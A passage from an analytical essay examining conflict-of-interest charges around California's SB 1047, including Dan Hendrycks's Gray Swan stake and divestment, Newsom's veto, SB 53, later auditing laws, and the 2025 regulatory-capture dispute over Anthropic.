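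He went further and speculated that Gray Swan might gain "enormous power" by setting the standards for the whole industry. The first version of his article had wrongly stated that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors, which would have made this easier to imagine. The arrangement it described resembles the accreditation scheme in the committee's June proposal. Under the final bill, state officials would have written the rules and kept them consistent with federal guidance.

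### The divestment and the argument over it

Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without shares. The company took no position on SB 1047. It said that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company", and that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. This answers the claim that Gray Swan wanted to be an auditor. It answers the claim about testing tools less well, because a customer could have used Shade to meet the bill's testing duties whatever Gray Swan had designed it for.

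Scott Alexander defended Hendrycks on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after the bill's defeat. He wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and had given away about $20 million in shares after "trolls" invented a conflict of interest. He corrected this in a footnote, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

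One of Alexander's readers objected in the comments that the critics might have been pointing out a real conflict, and that calling them trolls did not address that. Another wrote that Hendrycks had been "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and had divested only then. The timing weakens the divestment as evidence of character, because a man who cared only about passing the bill, or about his reputation, would have done the same. The xAI offer is better evidence, if Hendrycks's account of it is right, since nobody was pressing him to refuse. Goldman adds that Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year from xAI and later $12 a year from the data company Scale AI, with no shares in either.

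His work for xAI raised a different suspicion. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and a commenter thought that Musk, operating from Texas, wanted to burden his rivals in California. But Wiener had pointed out, in a reply that Friedman quotes, that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Musk would therefore have had to comply too.

Pirate Wires returned to the subject before the Assembly voted, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* by the policy analyst Ball. Ball acknowledged the divestment but thought the episode showed how easily conflicts arise when one person does research, lobbying and business at once. This is a fair and more modest version of Gorrell's charge.

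Ball's new evidence was weaker. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more housing built, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball therefore found it unsurprising that Wiener shared the effective altruists' opinions on AI. But Wiener had his own reasons to support housing, and the grants went to organisations that already agreed with him. To show that the grants influenced AI policy, Ball would need some sign that Wiener changed his position because of the money or feared losing it.

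### Conflict, motive and merits

Someone has a conflict of interest, with or without bad intent, when he stands to gain privately from a decision he is trying to influence for public reasons. By this standard Hendrycks had one in July 2024, even if the likely gain was small, and Gorrell was right to report it. Hendrycks had also testified for the bill two weeks before Gray Swan's public launch, when few outsiders could have known to ask about the company. He may have told Wiener's office privately, but Gorrell doesn't address this.

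The evidence that money motivated Hendrycks is weak. CAIS was warning about human extinction before Gray Swan existed, and its lobbying arm kept working for the bill after he gave up his shares, still defending it as "light-touch" in Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The simplest explanation is that Hendrycks believed what he said, though people do sometimes persist with a cause to save face.

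People with a financial interest in a bill can be right about it, whether they support or oppose it, so none of this settles whether SB 1047 was good policy. Pirate Wires also applied its conflict-of-interest test unevenly. Ball listed Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the senior academics who opposed the bill, without mentioning that LeCun worked for Meta, which also opposed it, or that Li had founded a start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against it.

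Alexander tried to directly test one claim about the bill's merits, the opponents' prediction that it would severely damage the AI industry. The day before the governor's decision, a prediction market gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors had believed the opponents, the veto should have raised the value of AI companies by about a third of the expected damage. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. This is decent evidence against catastrophe. It can't exclude moderate harm, because if investors had expected the bill to cut share prices by 3%, the veto would have raised them by only about 1%, which is an ordinary daily movement. The start-ups that opponents worried about also have no listed shares.

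### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected to its design. He argued that covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He did not mention CAIS, Hendrycks or Gray Swan, and he agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe.

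Alexander did not believe him. He pointed out that almost nobody had objected that the bill spared small models, and suspected that Newsom was repaying donors. One was the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help the governor survive a recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. This argument has the same gap as Gorrell's. Newsom plainly had a reason to please Conway, but Alexander has no evidence that he acted on it.

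Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and allows civil penalties. It builds on a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto. Li was one of them, and she welcomed the result.

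SB 53 left out mandatory outside audits, so it did not create the market that Gorrell had worried about. In September 2026, California adopted two further laws on AI auditing. One sets up a voluntary scheme in which assessors must be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Ramos in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Such rules address auditors who have a stake in the outcome, but they do less about someone who helps write a law and then sells the tools for complying with it.

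### The charge returns in 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks to mean that talk of AI safety was merely one company's commercial tactic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

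Gorrell had accused an adviser of creating customers for his own firm, whereas Sacks accused a large developer of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. The California bills don't fit Sacks's accusation well, because both put their main duties on companies like Anthropic and spared small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though they would have been among the incumbents it supposedly protected. A subtler version of the charge, that a company already spending heavily on safety gains when its rivals have to do the same, is harder to dismiss. Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary promises into law to create "a level playing field", according to the California State Senate. But such a company would gain whether or not its fears were sincere, so the gain doesn't prove that Anthropic was fear-mongering.

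The argument about money also came back. One critic told Fortune (2025) that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor in the field. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits. Its dominance is a reasonable worry, since groups that depend on one funder may avoid conclusions the funder would dislike. Testing this would require comparing their work with that of groups with other funders.

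Meanwhile, OpenAI was fighting Musk's lawsuit over its conversion into a for-profit business, and it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had filed a brief on Musk's side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the timing of the groups' opposition raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin, who had moved from the CAIS fund to Encode, received a subpoena at home and said that it also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a state bill. OpenAI did not need those messages to find out whether Musk was paying for Encode's campaign, because Encode's financial records could have shown that.
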